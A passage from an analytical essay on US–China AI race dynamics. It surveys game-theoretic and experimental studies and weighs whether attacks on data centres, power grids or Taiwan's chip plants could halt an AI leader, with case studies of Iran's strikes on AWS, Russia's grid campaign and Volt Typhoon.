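| Baseline | Baseline | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 70 and 30 | 50 and 10 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 and 50 | 30 and 30 |

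If c is 10, the countries face the prisoner's dilemma of the title. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50, although each would get 60 if both held back.

If c is 30, a country loses by being the only one to accelerate, so two cautious countries can stay cautious. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same, because 30 is better than 10. With these figures, it should accelerate if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will. A false alarm could therefore start a race that neither country wanted.

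Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which the countries earn some income from ordinary AI each round until one reaches AGI. Restraint is easier when AGI seems far away, because that income matters more. Suppose c is 10 and each country has to choose one pace for the whole race. If there is a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, both can stay at the baseline pace as long as this earns each at least about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference has to be at least 10.

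Neither country in this model can attack the other. c may include war, but it doesn't depend on who started the war or why. Suppose a country at the baseline pace could restore even odds against an accelerating rival by striking it. With the figures above, the strike would be worth 20 to that country, so it would attack only if it expected to lose less than 20 through retaliation. Retaliation by a nuclear power could cause a loss many times larger than everything else in the table.

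The model also assumes that both governments have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations. It therefore can't represent a mistaken belief like the missile gap.

### When sabotage is an option

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, presents a model in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Both economies would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but in the basic version of the model each does better by sabotaging the other, so both adopt a policy of sabotage.

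Some invented payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose each country gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both commit sabotage. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 6 and its victim gets 1. A country then gets 6 instead of 5 by sabotaging a rival that cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 by sabotaging a rival that also commits sabotage. Each country does better by committing sabotage whatever its rival does, even though mutual sabotage leaves both much worse off than cooperation.

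In this example, if retaliation for sabotage lowers the saboteur's payoff by more than 1, each country does better by cooperating, whatever its rival does. Root's result is therefore more plausible for deniable cyberattacks, which may bring little retaliation, than for missile strikes.

There is no public evidence that the two countries are sabotaging each other's AI projects on a large scale. This may count against the basic model, although successful sabotage might stay secret. It could also mean that neither government yet thinks the stakes are as high as the model assumes.

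Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repetition can help countries cooperate if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and caution brings large benefits in the meantime. The same institute published both models of the race within about a year. The threat of future punishment restrains a country only if it expects to be around, and still vulnerable, when the punishment comes. A breakthrough that could end the contest in any round weakens that threat.

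Finally, Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could make it worthwhile for the two countries to cooperate on preventing proliferation.

### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study what states do when they know, or don't know, each other's capabilities. They acknowledge that a rival may attack to prevent a shift in power, but they instead model the risk that the winner of a race causes a disaster because it neglected safety.

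In the model, a state gets 1 if it wins and uses the technology safely, 1 minus "enmity" if its rival does so, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity measures how much the state minds losing. Effort spent on safety makes a state less likely to win, by an amount that depends on the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance turns into victory.

The extreme case assumes that the better performer always wins, enmity is 0.9 and both states know the gap in their capabilities. If there is no gap, both abandon safety completely and a disaster is certain. If the gap is 0.45, the leader accepts a 50 per cent risk of disaster. If it is 0.9 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

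In this model, a large and well-known lead is the safest situation. The theory of preventive war suggests nearly the opposite, because a state that sees itself falling far behind has the most reason to attack. The conclusions differ because the trailing state in the model can only race or accept defeat, and it still receives a payoff of 0.1 if its rival wins safely. If it could also attack, it might prefer to take that risk.

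States that learn they are far apart may compete less, while those that learn they are close may cut corners to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is usually safer than secrecy, except when races are very decisive. In the example they plot, where capabilities run from 0 to 1.44, secrecy is safer above a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives about 95 per cent. A government's view of transparency in AI should therefore depend partly on whether it expects a lead of a few months to settle the race.

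Their historical examples fit this pattern. In October 1957, Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped the United States would give up if it believed it was far behind. But Americans couldn't check the claim, so they built more missiles and had over 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. By contrast, Argentina and Brazil have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but know they are far behind the nuclear powers, and have not raced to catch up. These examples don't test the model, because the researchers could choose cases that suited it.

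In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of risky technology races, a trailing state avoids using a dangerous technology until it catches up, but only if hostility between the rivals is low or moderate, or if the trailing state is not very capable.

Bas and Coe (2016), cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues, modelled a strong state receiving imperfect intelligence about a rival's weapons programme. The estimated time until the programme was complete predicted preventive war better than its existence alone. This may be the most relevant result for predicting an attack, and it implies that an intelligence report of Chinese AGI in 12 months would be much more dangerous than a report that China was working on AGI.

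### Opposite conclusions from similar races

Small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse the advice drawn from it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), states race to deploy AGI even though each expects to lose by deploying it, because they expect to lose more by coming second. ("Preemption" here means deploying first, not attacking.) For example, if a state expects to lose 10 by coming first and 50 by coming second, both states will race, although neither would lose anything if both stopped. The study concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change these incentives.

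*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A central assumption is that an uncontrolled superintelligence may be worse for a country than subordination to its rival. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For illustration, suppose subordination does a country 100 units of harm. If losing control of AI does 1,000 units, the expected harm from a 15 per cent risk is 150, which is worse than certain subordination. If losing control also does only 100 units, the expected harm is 15, and the country will accept the risk to avoid subordination.

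The disagreement over which of these figures is closer to the truth is about how bad the outcomes would be, and more mathematics can't resolve it. These models are more useful for finding the beliefs that change a government's best choice, including how much the winner gains, how soon AGI will arrive and whether loss of control is worse than defeat.

### Experiments and surveys

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when they fall behind. It analysed the choices of 338 people, who were matched in pairs. In each round, participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice increased a participant's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60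 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more cautious than those facing 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just done so. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

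This modestly supports the idea that people take more risks when they fear falling behind. The researchers didn't randomly assign who was behind, so a participant's position partly reflected earlier choices. Participants also couldn't attack each other, and they bore the risks they took. A frightened government might prefer to impose risks on its rival.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) is a survey of attitudes to military AI in nine countries. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six uses of AI on a seven-point scale. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes to fully autonomous lethal force. The survey therefore measures support for a country's own armed forces using AI, not support for attacking another country's AI.

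Researchers could study the second question fairly easily with a survey experiment. They could tell randomly chosen respondents that a rival was one month or two years ahead, and vary whether the lead was permanent and whether the rival had nuclear weapons. They could then ask everyone whether they would support sabotage or an air strike. The answers would show how the belief affects public opinion, though leaders might choose differently because they have access to secret intelligence and are responsible for the consequences.

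Forecasts could quantify the risk, but most estimates so far are personal judgements like Delaney's. A forecasting tournament would also be hard to score, because forecasters who correctly predicted sabotage would appear wrong if nobody discovered it. Even after an open strike on a data centre, the judges would have to establish the attacker's motive.

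## Could an attack on AI infrastructure stop the leader?

A government that fears a rival's AI lead would attack only if it also believed that force could stop the rival. A leader with many data centres can lose one and carry on, so the value of an attack depends on how long it would delay the leader and how the leader would respond.

### Why electricity matters

A data centre can't run without power. Power is also a convenient measure of a site's size. Epoch AI's *Data centers*, a database that relies on satellite images and permits, lists 1,246 megawatts of computing hardware at the largest site and 636 at the fifth largest. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 per cent to the hardware figures. These figures are all estimates,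 and Epoch AI expects about one in five to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, but no site holds much of the world's capacity. The largest accounts for about 8 per cent of the power at the 99 sites in the database, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September 2026 that the sites it then tracked held 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If power is a fair guide to computing, the largest site has 3 or 4 per cent of the world total, although it may provide a much larger share of the computing used by the company that relies on it.

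Data centres usually draw power from the local grid and keep backup generators for blackouts. Many developers now also plan their own power stations, mostly because grid connections take too long. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported in March that data centres worldwide had 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power in operation and that companies planned about 114 more. An analysis in E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* found that 30 per cent of planned data centre capacity would use power from plants that developers build themselves.

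A site with its own power station could keep working through a wider blackout, so the boom in building them may make American AI harder to interrupt, though that isn't its purpose. But IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes many of the power station projects as at an early stage, and notes that on-site generators struggle to follow AI's large, rapid swings in demand. By July 2026, Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026) was reporting doubts about the power stations' reliability and opposition from local residents.

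### How much time would the leader lose?

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long it takes to build each kind of facility. The estimates are for planned commercial projects, so they are only a rough guide to how long recovery from an attack would take.

| What the leader loses | Time to build a new one | What reduces the effect |
|---|---|---|
| A very large power plant | 2–3 years | Other plants on the grid, backup and on-site generation |
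| A data centre | 1–2 years | Spare capacity at other sites |
| A cutting-edge chip plant | 4–5 years | Chips already in use, plants elsewhere |

GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for building the very largest data centres. Elon Musk's xAI built one in 122 days, and a government that considered its AI programme a matter of survival might build even faster.

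When the harm occurs also depends on the target. If a data centre loses power, work stops at once, but it can resume when the power returns because the chips are intact. If the building burns down, the owner has to replace the chips too. The loss of a chip plant does not interrupt work at existing data centres, but it slows growth for years for everyone who buys from that plant.

Rapid growth makes some losses easier to recover from. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's computing power was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, a developer that lost 8 per cent of its computing power would recover in less than six weeks, and one that lost half would need between ten and 11 months. An attacker would have to destroy about a third of the developer's computing power to set it back by six months, which is Delaney's test of a successful attack.

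This calculation assumes that only computing power matters and that new chips keep arriving at the usual rate. Even so, it helps explain why Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit enough targets without nuclear weapons.

### Spreading the work over many sites

A developer usually trains a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine what the copies have learned. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's version. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the researchers used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) across four regions of the United States. The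 model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre. If one site failed, the project lost only the work that site had done since the last exchange.

Twelve billion parameters is small by frontier AI standards, so the test doesn't prove that the method works for the biggest models. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examined a much larger hypothetical project, with 23 sites and 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, and concluded that it was technically feasible. If the sites were equal, losing one would reduce the project's computing power by about 4 per cent.

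This kind of protection is mostly available to companies and states that can afford private networks. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, groups that pool computers over the ordinary internet probably won't gather enough computing power to compete at the frontier this decade.

A dispersed AI programme is harder to stop, but a rival who can't see it may assume the worst. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports a worry that decentralized training would make it harder for governments to track who has enough computing power to train a frontier model.

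### Knowing when to attack

A single data centre may run many jobs at once, so an attacker can't infer a huge training run from a huge building.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is within a year of superintelligence. The attacker's intelligence agencies would warn of this in 80 per cent of cases where it was true and 10 per cent of cases where it was false. In 1,000 such cases, they would give 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones. An attacker that acted on every warning would be wrong about 70 per cent of the time, despite having fairly good intelligence.

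Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most AI companies have such poor security that a capable state can find out what is happening inside them. They don't expect an intelligence recursion to be too fast to interrupt, but say that if it were, states could agree on earlier limits with a wider safety margin and enforce them through inspections.

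Delaney argues that vague limits can deter, and gives a good example. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so.

These answers work reasonably well for a slow recursion in a company full of foreign spies. They help less if a new algorithm produces a sudden jump in capabilities, although Delaney thinks this would be surprising given how steady progress has been. Spies may also lose their access, since a company that fears sabotage has a strong reason to improve its security. A vague threat may make the leader more careful, but the government that made it still has to decide when to carry it out.

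Mazarr doubts there will be a right moment to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If he is right, a potential attacker would never get a clear signal of when to act, but would also have less to fear, because no single step would give its rival control over everyone else.

### Models that survive the building

A trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy to several places, so destroying the data centre that produced it doesn't destroy the model. An older model may also be quick to retrain. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one American site could train 23 models on the scale of GPT-4 in a month. OpenAI had needed 90 to 100 days to train the original. The newest models take far more computing power, so replacing one would take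 much longer.

Because AI models are easy to copy, the trailing state can also steal them instead of attacking. Delaney suggests that if China could keep stealing American models well into an intelligence explosion, the United States might never get far enough ahead to frighten it. An attack on the data centers that produce those models would then slow China as well as the United States.

But a stolen model is less useful to a country with fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre the Chinese company Huawei equipped with its own chips has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in the United States. If both sites ran the same model, the American site could run about 14 copies for every copy at the Huawei site. In an intelligence explosion, the copies would do the research, so this difference could matter more than who had the better model.

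An attack on AI infrastructure could slow an intelligence recursion even if the leader's model survived. Hendrycks and Khoja don't discuss surviving copies directly, but they emphasize the importance of hardware. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment, and a leader that lost most of its chips could not run enough copies of its model to do research at full speed. An attack would be much less effective against a model that was already dangerous when running on a small number of chips.

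Delaney adds that an attacker might not need to destroy anything if it could make the leader distrust its own model. The United States might not use a model for sensitive military work if China claimed to have tampered with it, even if the claim was false.

### Buying time and provoking the leader

Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on a system of verification. They don't claim that sabotage would stop a determined rival forever. The objection that sabotage would only delay a rival is therefore weaker if the attacks lead to an agreement.

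The more an attack harms the attacker, the longer it must delay the leader to be worthwhile. In the worked example from Fearon's model, an attack that lowered the attacker's payoff by 1 had to delay the leader by about four years, while one that lowered it by 0.2 had to delay the leader by one year. Of the facilities in the table, only a cutting-edge chip plant takes more than four years to replace. At most sites, losing a data centre might delay the leader by a year, or less if the leader had spare capacity, so attacking one would be worthwhile only if it did the attacker very little harm.

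An attack on AI infrastructure is unlikely to stop the leader if the leader retaliates. Delaney points out that this infrastructure is so closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces that the victim may see an attack as more serious than the attacker intended. Delaney, like Hendrycks and Khoja, hopes that starting with minor sabotage would leave time to negotiate.

But minor sabotage also causes the shortest delay. A fast-growing developer could replace a loss of a few per cent within weeks, and it would know that it had an enemy. It could then protect its work better or spread it over more sites, just as Iran moved sensitive equipment to deeper sites before the 2026 war.

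But protection would be expensive. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily, and Delaney thinks the effort to protect them could give China a chance to catch up. These drawbacks are a good answer to the claim that sabotage would achieve nothing, but sabotage could still provoke the leader. A government that had just lost a data centre to a foreign attack might well spend whatever it took to finish the project, and look for a way to hit back.

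### Taiwan's chip plants

The facilities that take longest to replace are concentrated in Taiwan, where the United States and China are most likely to fight. A blockade or invasion could slow American AI for years without an attack on American territory.

The main argument that an American lead built on Taiwanese chips raises the risk of conflict over Taiwan is that an attack on AI infrastructure could stop the leader. Hendrycks and Khoja say the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Epoch AI's figures on construction times support the longer end of that range. TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, is building plants in Arizona, but each takes about three years to build, not counting permits and other preparation.

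China might also hope to capture AI data centres. Two American defence scholars writing for the Modern War Institute note that developers are building them in southern Taiwan, far from Taipei, the focus of most invasion scenarios. They suggest that seizing the centres intact could become a Chinese military objective, though this is not evidence that China plans to do so.

Capturing a chip plant in working order would be much harder than shutting one down. The most advanced plants rely on equipment that comes largely from ASML, a Dutch company, and delivery normally takes 12 to 18 months. If China invaded Taiwan, it could hardly count on help from ASML or from the Taiwanese engineers who run the plants. It could probably cut off the United States' supply of these chips without being able to make them itself.

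Some people call the plants Taiwan's "silicon shield", because a war would cut off chips that China's own manufacturers need and other countries would have strong reasons to prevent such a war. A blockade would also be poorly suited to stopping an intelligence explosion already under way, because American data centres would keep their existing chips and Washington would have months to respond before the shortage did much harm. If the United States tried to break the blockade, China would face a war between nuclear powers, which quiet sabotage might have avoided.

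As the United States makes more chips at home, a blockade of Taiwan would do less damage to American AI, which should reduce China's incentive to impose one. But China might prefer to act before it loses this leverage, and Taiwan might worry that the United States would have less reason to defend it.

China claimed Taiwan long before AI became a concern, and chips are unlikely to be its main reason for a blockade or an invasion. They seem more likely to affect when China acts, or to be the deciding factor in a crisis that began over something else.

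### How export controls change China's calculation

American controls on chip exports make it harder for China to catch up, but they also reduce what China would lose if Taiwan's chip plants stopped working.

Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and adds 50 a year, all with chips from Taiwan. China has ten units and adds two a year with its own chips, plus three with Taiwanese-made chips if Washington allows the sales. A blockade stops Taiwan's production for two years. At the end of that time, the two countries have:

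| Policy and event | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales allowed, no blockade | 200 | 20 | 10 to 1 |
| Sales allowed, blockade | 100 | 14 | 7 to 1 |
| Strict controls, no blockade | 200 | 14 | 14 to 1 |
| Strict controls, blockade | 100 | 14 | 7 to 1 |

With strict controls, the blockade halves the American advantage without reducing China's computing power. If the United States allows sales, China loses six units of computing power and the American advantage shrinks by less. In both cases the United States keeps a smaller lead, with seven times as much computing power as China. The numbers are invented and don't include trade, sanctions or the war itself, which would probably matter far more to Beijing than chips.

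Continued American chip sales would give China a good deal to lose from a blockade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, they would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable.

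The Council on Foreign Relations uses its estimate to argue for keeping the controls, because sales on that scale could seriously erode the American lead. A smaller lead would give China less reason to attack out of fear of subordination, but it would also strengthen China, which might go to war over Taiwan for other reasons.

China could also get around the problem by making its own chips, which has been its main response to the controls so far. This response is the best available evidence that the controls have not made a blockade attractive. But the evidence covers only a few years, and Beijing doesn't seem to have thought during that time that AI would decide the balance of power.

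China will be slow to catch up in AI chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying the two suggests that Huawei's output of computing power will rise from about half a per cent of Nvidia's to about 1 per cent. A Chinese government that expected a long contest could accept that and keep building. If it came to believe that the contest would be over by 2028, it could not win in time with its own chip industry, and Taiwan's chip plants would look much more important.

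## Why have states attacked power grids and data centres?

States have attacked, or prepared to attack, the kind of infrastructure AI depends on. Iran hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in 2026, Russia has attacked Ukraine's power grid since 2015, and American agencies say Chinese hackers spent years inside American utilities' networks. The known motives relate to war or preparation for it, and no public evidence ties any of these operations to a perceived AI lead.

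### Iran's strikes on Amazon

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two of them, in the United Arab Emirates, and that a drone landing nearby had damaged the third, in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Banks, payment services, delivery apps and business software across the region suffered outages.

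Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that run other people's computing on a vast scale. Data centres had already been the target of cyberattacks in wartime. In 2024 hackers associated with Ukraine's security service claimed to have virtually destroyed one that served Russia's armed forces and energy companies, according to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026).

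AWS groups its data centres into "availability zones" so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. If each of three zones had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, two or more would fail in the same year only about once in 3,400 years. Such calculations are useless for missile and drone attacks, because an enemy who can hit one zone will probably try to hit the next. The first attack took two of the UAE's three zones offline. Bahrain lost one zone in March and another in April, after which AWS could not run its Bahrain services at all.

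AWS warned in early March that recovery would be slow. In mid-September it said that it could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of the UAE zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. By April, most customers in Bahrain had followed AWS's advice to move their work to other regions. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that some data that customers had not moved or backed up is permanently lost. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

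Iran has claimed more damage than the evidence supports. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had "attacked and destroyed" an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, according to Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. After a strike on 1 April, Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed only a fire at a company's premises. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed an Amazon site with cruise missiles. *Renewed Attack*, an article on a German technology news site, found no independent confirmation at the time. ICT Business reports that European satellite images show damage at two sites in Bahrain, one of which hosts Amazon Web Services equipment. The images make it likely that Iran hit its claimed targets, but they don't establish that it destroyed them.

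A claimed strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai is more doubtful. The Modern War Institute describes the site as damaged, but *The Year US Corporations Used AI to Allegedly Help Commit War Crimes* (Armitage, 2026) reports that Dubai's authorities called the claim false.

### Iran's stated reasons

Iran has explained these attacks and threats differently as the war has gone on:

- In March the Fars news agency, which is close to the Guards, said that Iran had hit the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) quotes the statement.
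- On 31 March the Guards named 18 companies as targets, including Microsoft, Google and Oracle. They called American technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026), and promised to punish them for each further killing of an Iranian leader.
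- In July the Guards presented their missile attack as a reply to an American strike on Iran's unfinished nuclear power station at Darkhovin, the trade publication Capacity reported. They also said that the Amazon building gave intelligence support to American forces, according to Cumhuriyet's *İran’dan Amazon’un Bahreyn’deki veri merkezine saldırı*.
- In October and November Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened American data centres in the region if the United States resumed full-scale war.

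Rezaei's threat is the most closely related to AI leadership, because he singled out data centres that American companies are building for AI. But he focused on the economic damage, telling CNN that attacking them could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century", as Cook (2026) reports in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*. He wanted to deter the United States from bombing Iran again, and would presumably have threatened another industry if investors had put as much money into it. He named no sites and did not say that Iran had ordered an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century*.

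The threat also seems exaggerated. Stephen N R (2026) points out in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Gulf states have shown they can intercept many missiles and drones, and that Rezaei offered no evidence for a crash worse than the one in 1929. Destroying some unfinished buildings could frighten investors and raise insurance costs, but most of the American AI industry is elsewhere.

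A hidden fear of American AI dominance would explain very little about Iran's attacks, although governments don't always give their real reasons. Iran is not competing to build the most capable AI, and there is no sign that the damaged sites were used to train frontier models. The outages hit banks and delivery apps, and customers could move their work to other countries, so the attacks would have done almost nothing to slow American AI.

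AI does appear in Iran's reasoning in another way, because Iran says that American AI is already helping its enemies find and kill its leaders. A government can object to this current military use without having a view on who will reach AGI first.

### Did the sites serve the American military?

Iran's main justification depends on a claim that outsiders can't check. The US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence work. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim about Bahrain. The newsletter article *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations.

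None of this establishes that the damaged buildings were used for military work, since a company can serve military and civilian customers from different buildings. Amazon also sells the US government separate cloud regions for classified work, so an ordinary commercial site in Bahrain is less likely to have held the most sensitive material. It might still have handled routine military computing, such as logistics for the nearby American naval base.

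Neither side has much reason to say whether the sites supported American operations. Admitting that they did would strengthen Iran's case and alarm Amazon's other customers. A denial would be hard to prove without revealing where the military does its computing.

### Russia's attacks on Ukraine's grid

Russia's campaign against Ukraine's electricity supply began with hacking. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. A year later, they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In 2020, the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over these and other attacks.

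The motive for the 2015 attack is uncertain. It may have been retaliation, because a month earlier saboteurs in southern Ukraine had blown up power lines to Crimea, which Russia had seized in 2014. But the hackers had entered the power companies' networks months before the sabotage, so they may have sought the ability to cause a blackout before they had a reason to use it.

The missile and drone campaign that began on 10 October 2022 did far more harm:

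| Period | Means | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Cyberattack | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
| December 2016 | Cyberattack | About a fifth of Kyiv's supply lost for an hour |
| 2022–23 | Missiles, drones and occupation | About half of Ukraine's generating capacity occupied, destroyed or damaged |
| March–May 2024 | Missiles and drones | About 9 gigawatts of generating capacity lost, half of the previous winter's peak demand |
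| January 2026 | Missiles and drones | About 6,000 apartment blocks in Kyiv, roughly half the total, without heating after one attack |

The figure for 2022–23 comes from the International Energy Agency, and those for 2024 and 2026 come mainly from Ukrainian officials. Adding the figures together would count some plants more than once, because crews repaired them between attacks and Russia then hit them again.

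Russia has been fairly open about its purposes. In November 2022 the Kremlin's spokesman said that Ukraine could end its people's suffering by meeting Russia's demands. President Putin later described the strikes as a response to Ukrainian attacks on Russian energy sites and a way to weaken Ukraine's arms industry. An AI lead is an unlikely motive, since Ukraine is not competing for AI leadership and the campaign started with hacking in 2015, long before governments worried about a race to AGI.

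Russia's attacks on the power grid have hurt Ukraine's war effort without stopping it. Factories lost working hours or paid for generators, and railways had to use diesel engines when the overhead lines failed. Ukraine also had to place scarce air defences around cities and power stations, even though its troops also needed them. But it was still fighting in early 2026, in the fourth winter since the missile campaign began.

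Coercion seems to have failed at first. In September 2022, just before the campaign, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 87 per cent of Ukrainians opposed giving up territory. In December, 85 per cent still did. Opposition fell in later years, but the blackouts are only one of many possible causes.

Repairs and outside help explain much of Ukraine's endurance. Engineers patched damaged equipment, foreign governments sent transformers and generators, and Ukraine connected its grid to the rest of Europe's in March 2022. By the end of 2024 it could import up to 2.1 gigawatts, enough to replace just under a quarter of the capacity it had lost that spring.

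This experience suggests that stopping an AI programme by attacking a grid would be hard. The cyberattacks disrupted power for only hours. The missiles disrupted it for much longer, but Russia had to keep firing them for years at a much weaker neighbour with which it was already fighting a full-scale war. An AI developer might be easier to disrupt than an army, since large data centres need a lot of steady power and an army can run on diesel. But a government that considered AI vital could cut power to other users first.

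### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers who, according to the United States and several of its allies, work for the Chinese state. Microsoft and government agencies first described the group publicly in May 2023. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners said that the hackers had kept access to some networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations for at least five years.

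CISA and its partners judged with high confidence that these hackers were preparing to disrupt essential services in a crisis. They thought the hackers were not there to steal information, because the places they had entered had little intelligence value. American Security Project reports that the FBI identified about 200 affected organisations, and that the group spent ten months inside the network of a small-town electricity and water department in Massachusetts.

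No one has publicly shown that Volt Typhoon turned anything off. It behaved differently from the hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards who attacked a Pennsylvania water authority in November 2023 and left a message on a screen saying that Israeli-made equipment was a legitimate target. Hackers who want to cause a blackout in a future war can't seek attention this way, because they have to stay hidden until then.

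China denies involvement. Its foreign ministry has accused Washington of spreading disinformation, and a Chinese government cybersecurity centre published reports in 2024 claiming that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group or an American invention. However, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to admitting the operation at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Americans present thought the officials were linking it to US support for Taiwan. This evidence is only suggestive, because the remarks were reportedly indirect and the account comes from the American side.

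The link to Taiwan is plausible but less certain than some summaries imply. American Security Project writes that the hackers explicitly aimed to cause disruption during a conflict over Taiwan. In their 2024 advisory, CISA and its partners referred more generally to a major crisis or conflict with the United States. Taiwan is the most likely cause of such a conflict, and blackouts in the United States could delay American forces or make the public less willing to fight.

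The timing also counts against an AI motive. Access that was five years old in February 2024 began by early 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released and the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The targets also fit a war plan, since ports, pipelines and water companies matter to an army on the move but mostly have little to do with training AI models.

Such access can be used for other purposes, though. Hackers who can disrupt a utility during a war over Taiwan might also be able to disrupt one that supplies a data centre. If Beijing came to fear an American lead in AI, it might already have some of the means to act on that fear. It is unclear whether the hackers still have this access, because American agencies have spent years trying to remove them.

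Some attacks may also have gone unreported. The American Security Project says that data centre operators have no general duty to report physical intrusions, so the authorities and the public hear about few of them. It also says that protesters and anti-AI groups have attacked equipment at American data centres with homemade explosives, and that Americans are more likely than foreign states to carry out physical attacks there. An unexplained explosion at a data centre would therefore be poor evidence that a foreign government had acted out of fear.

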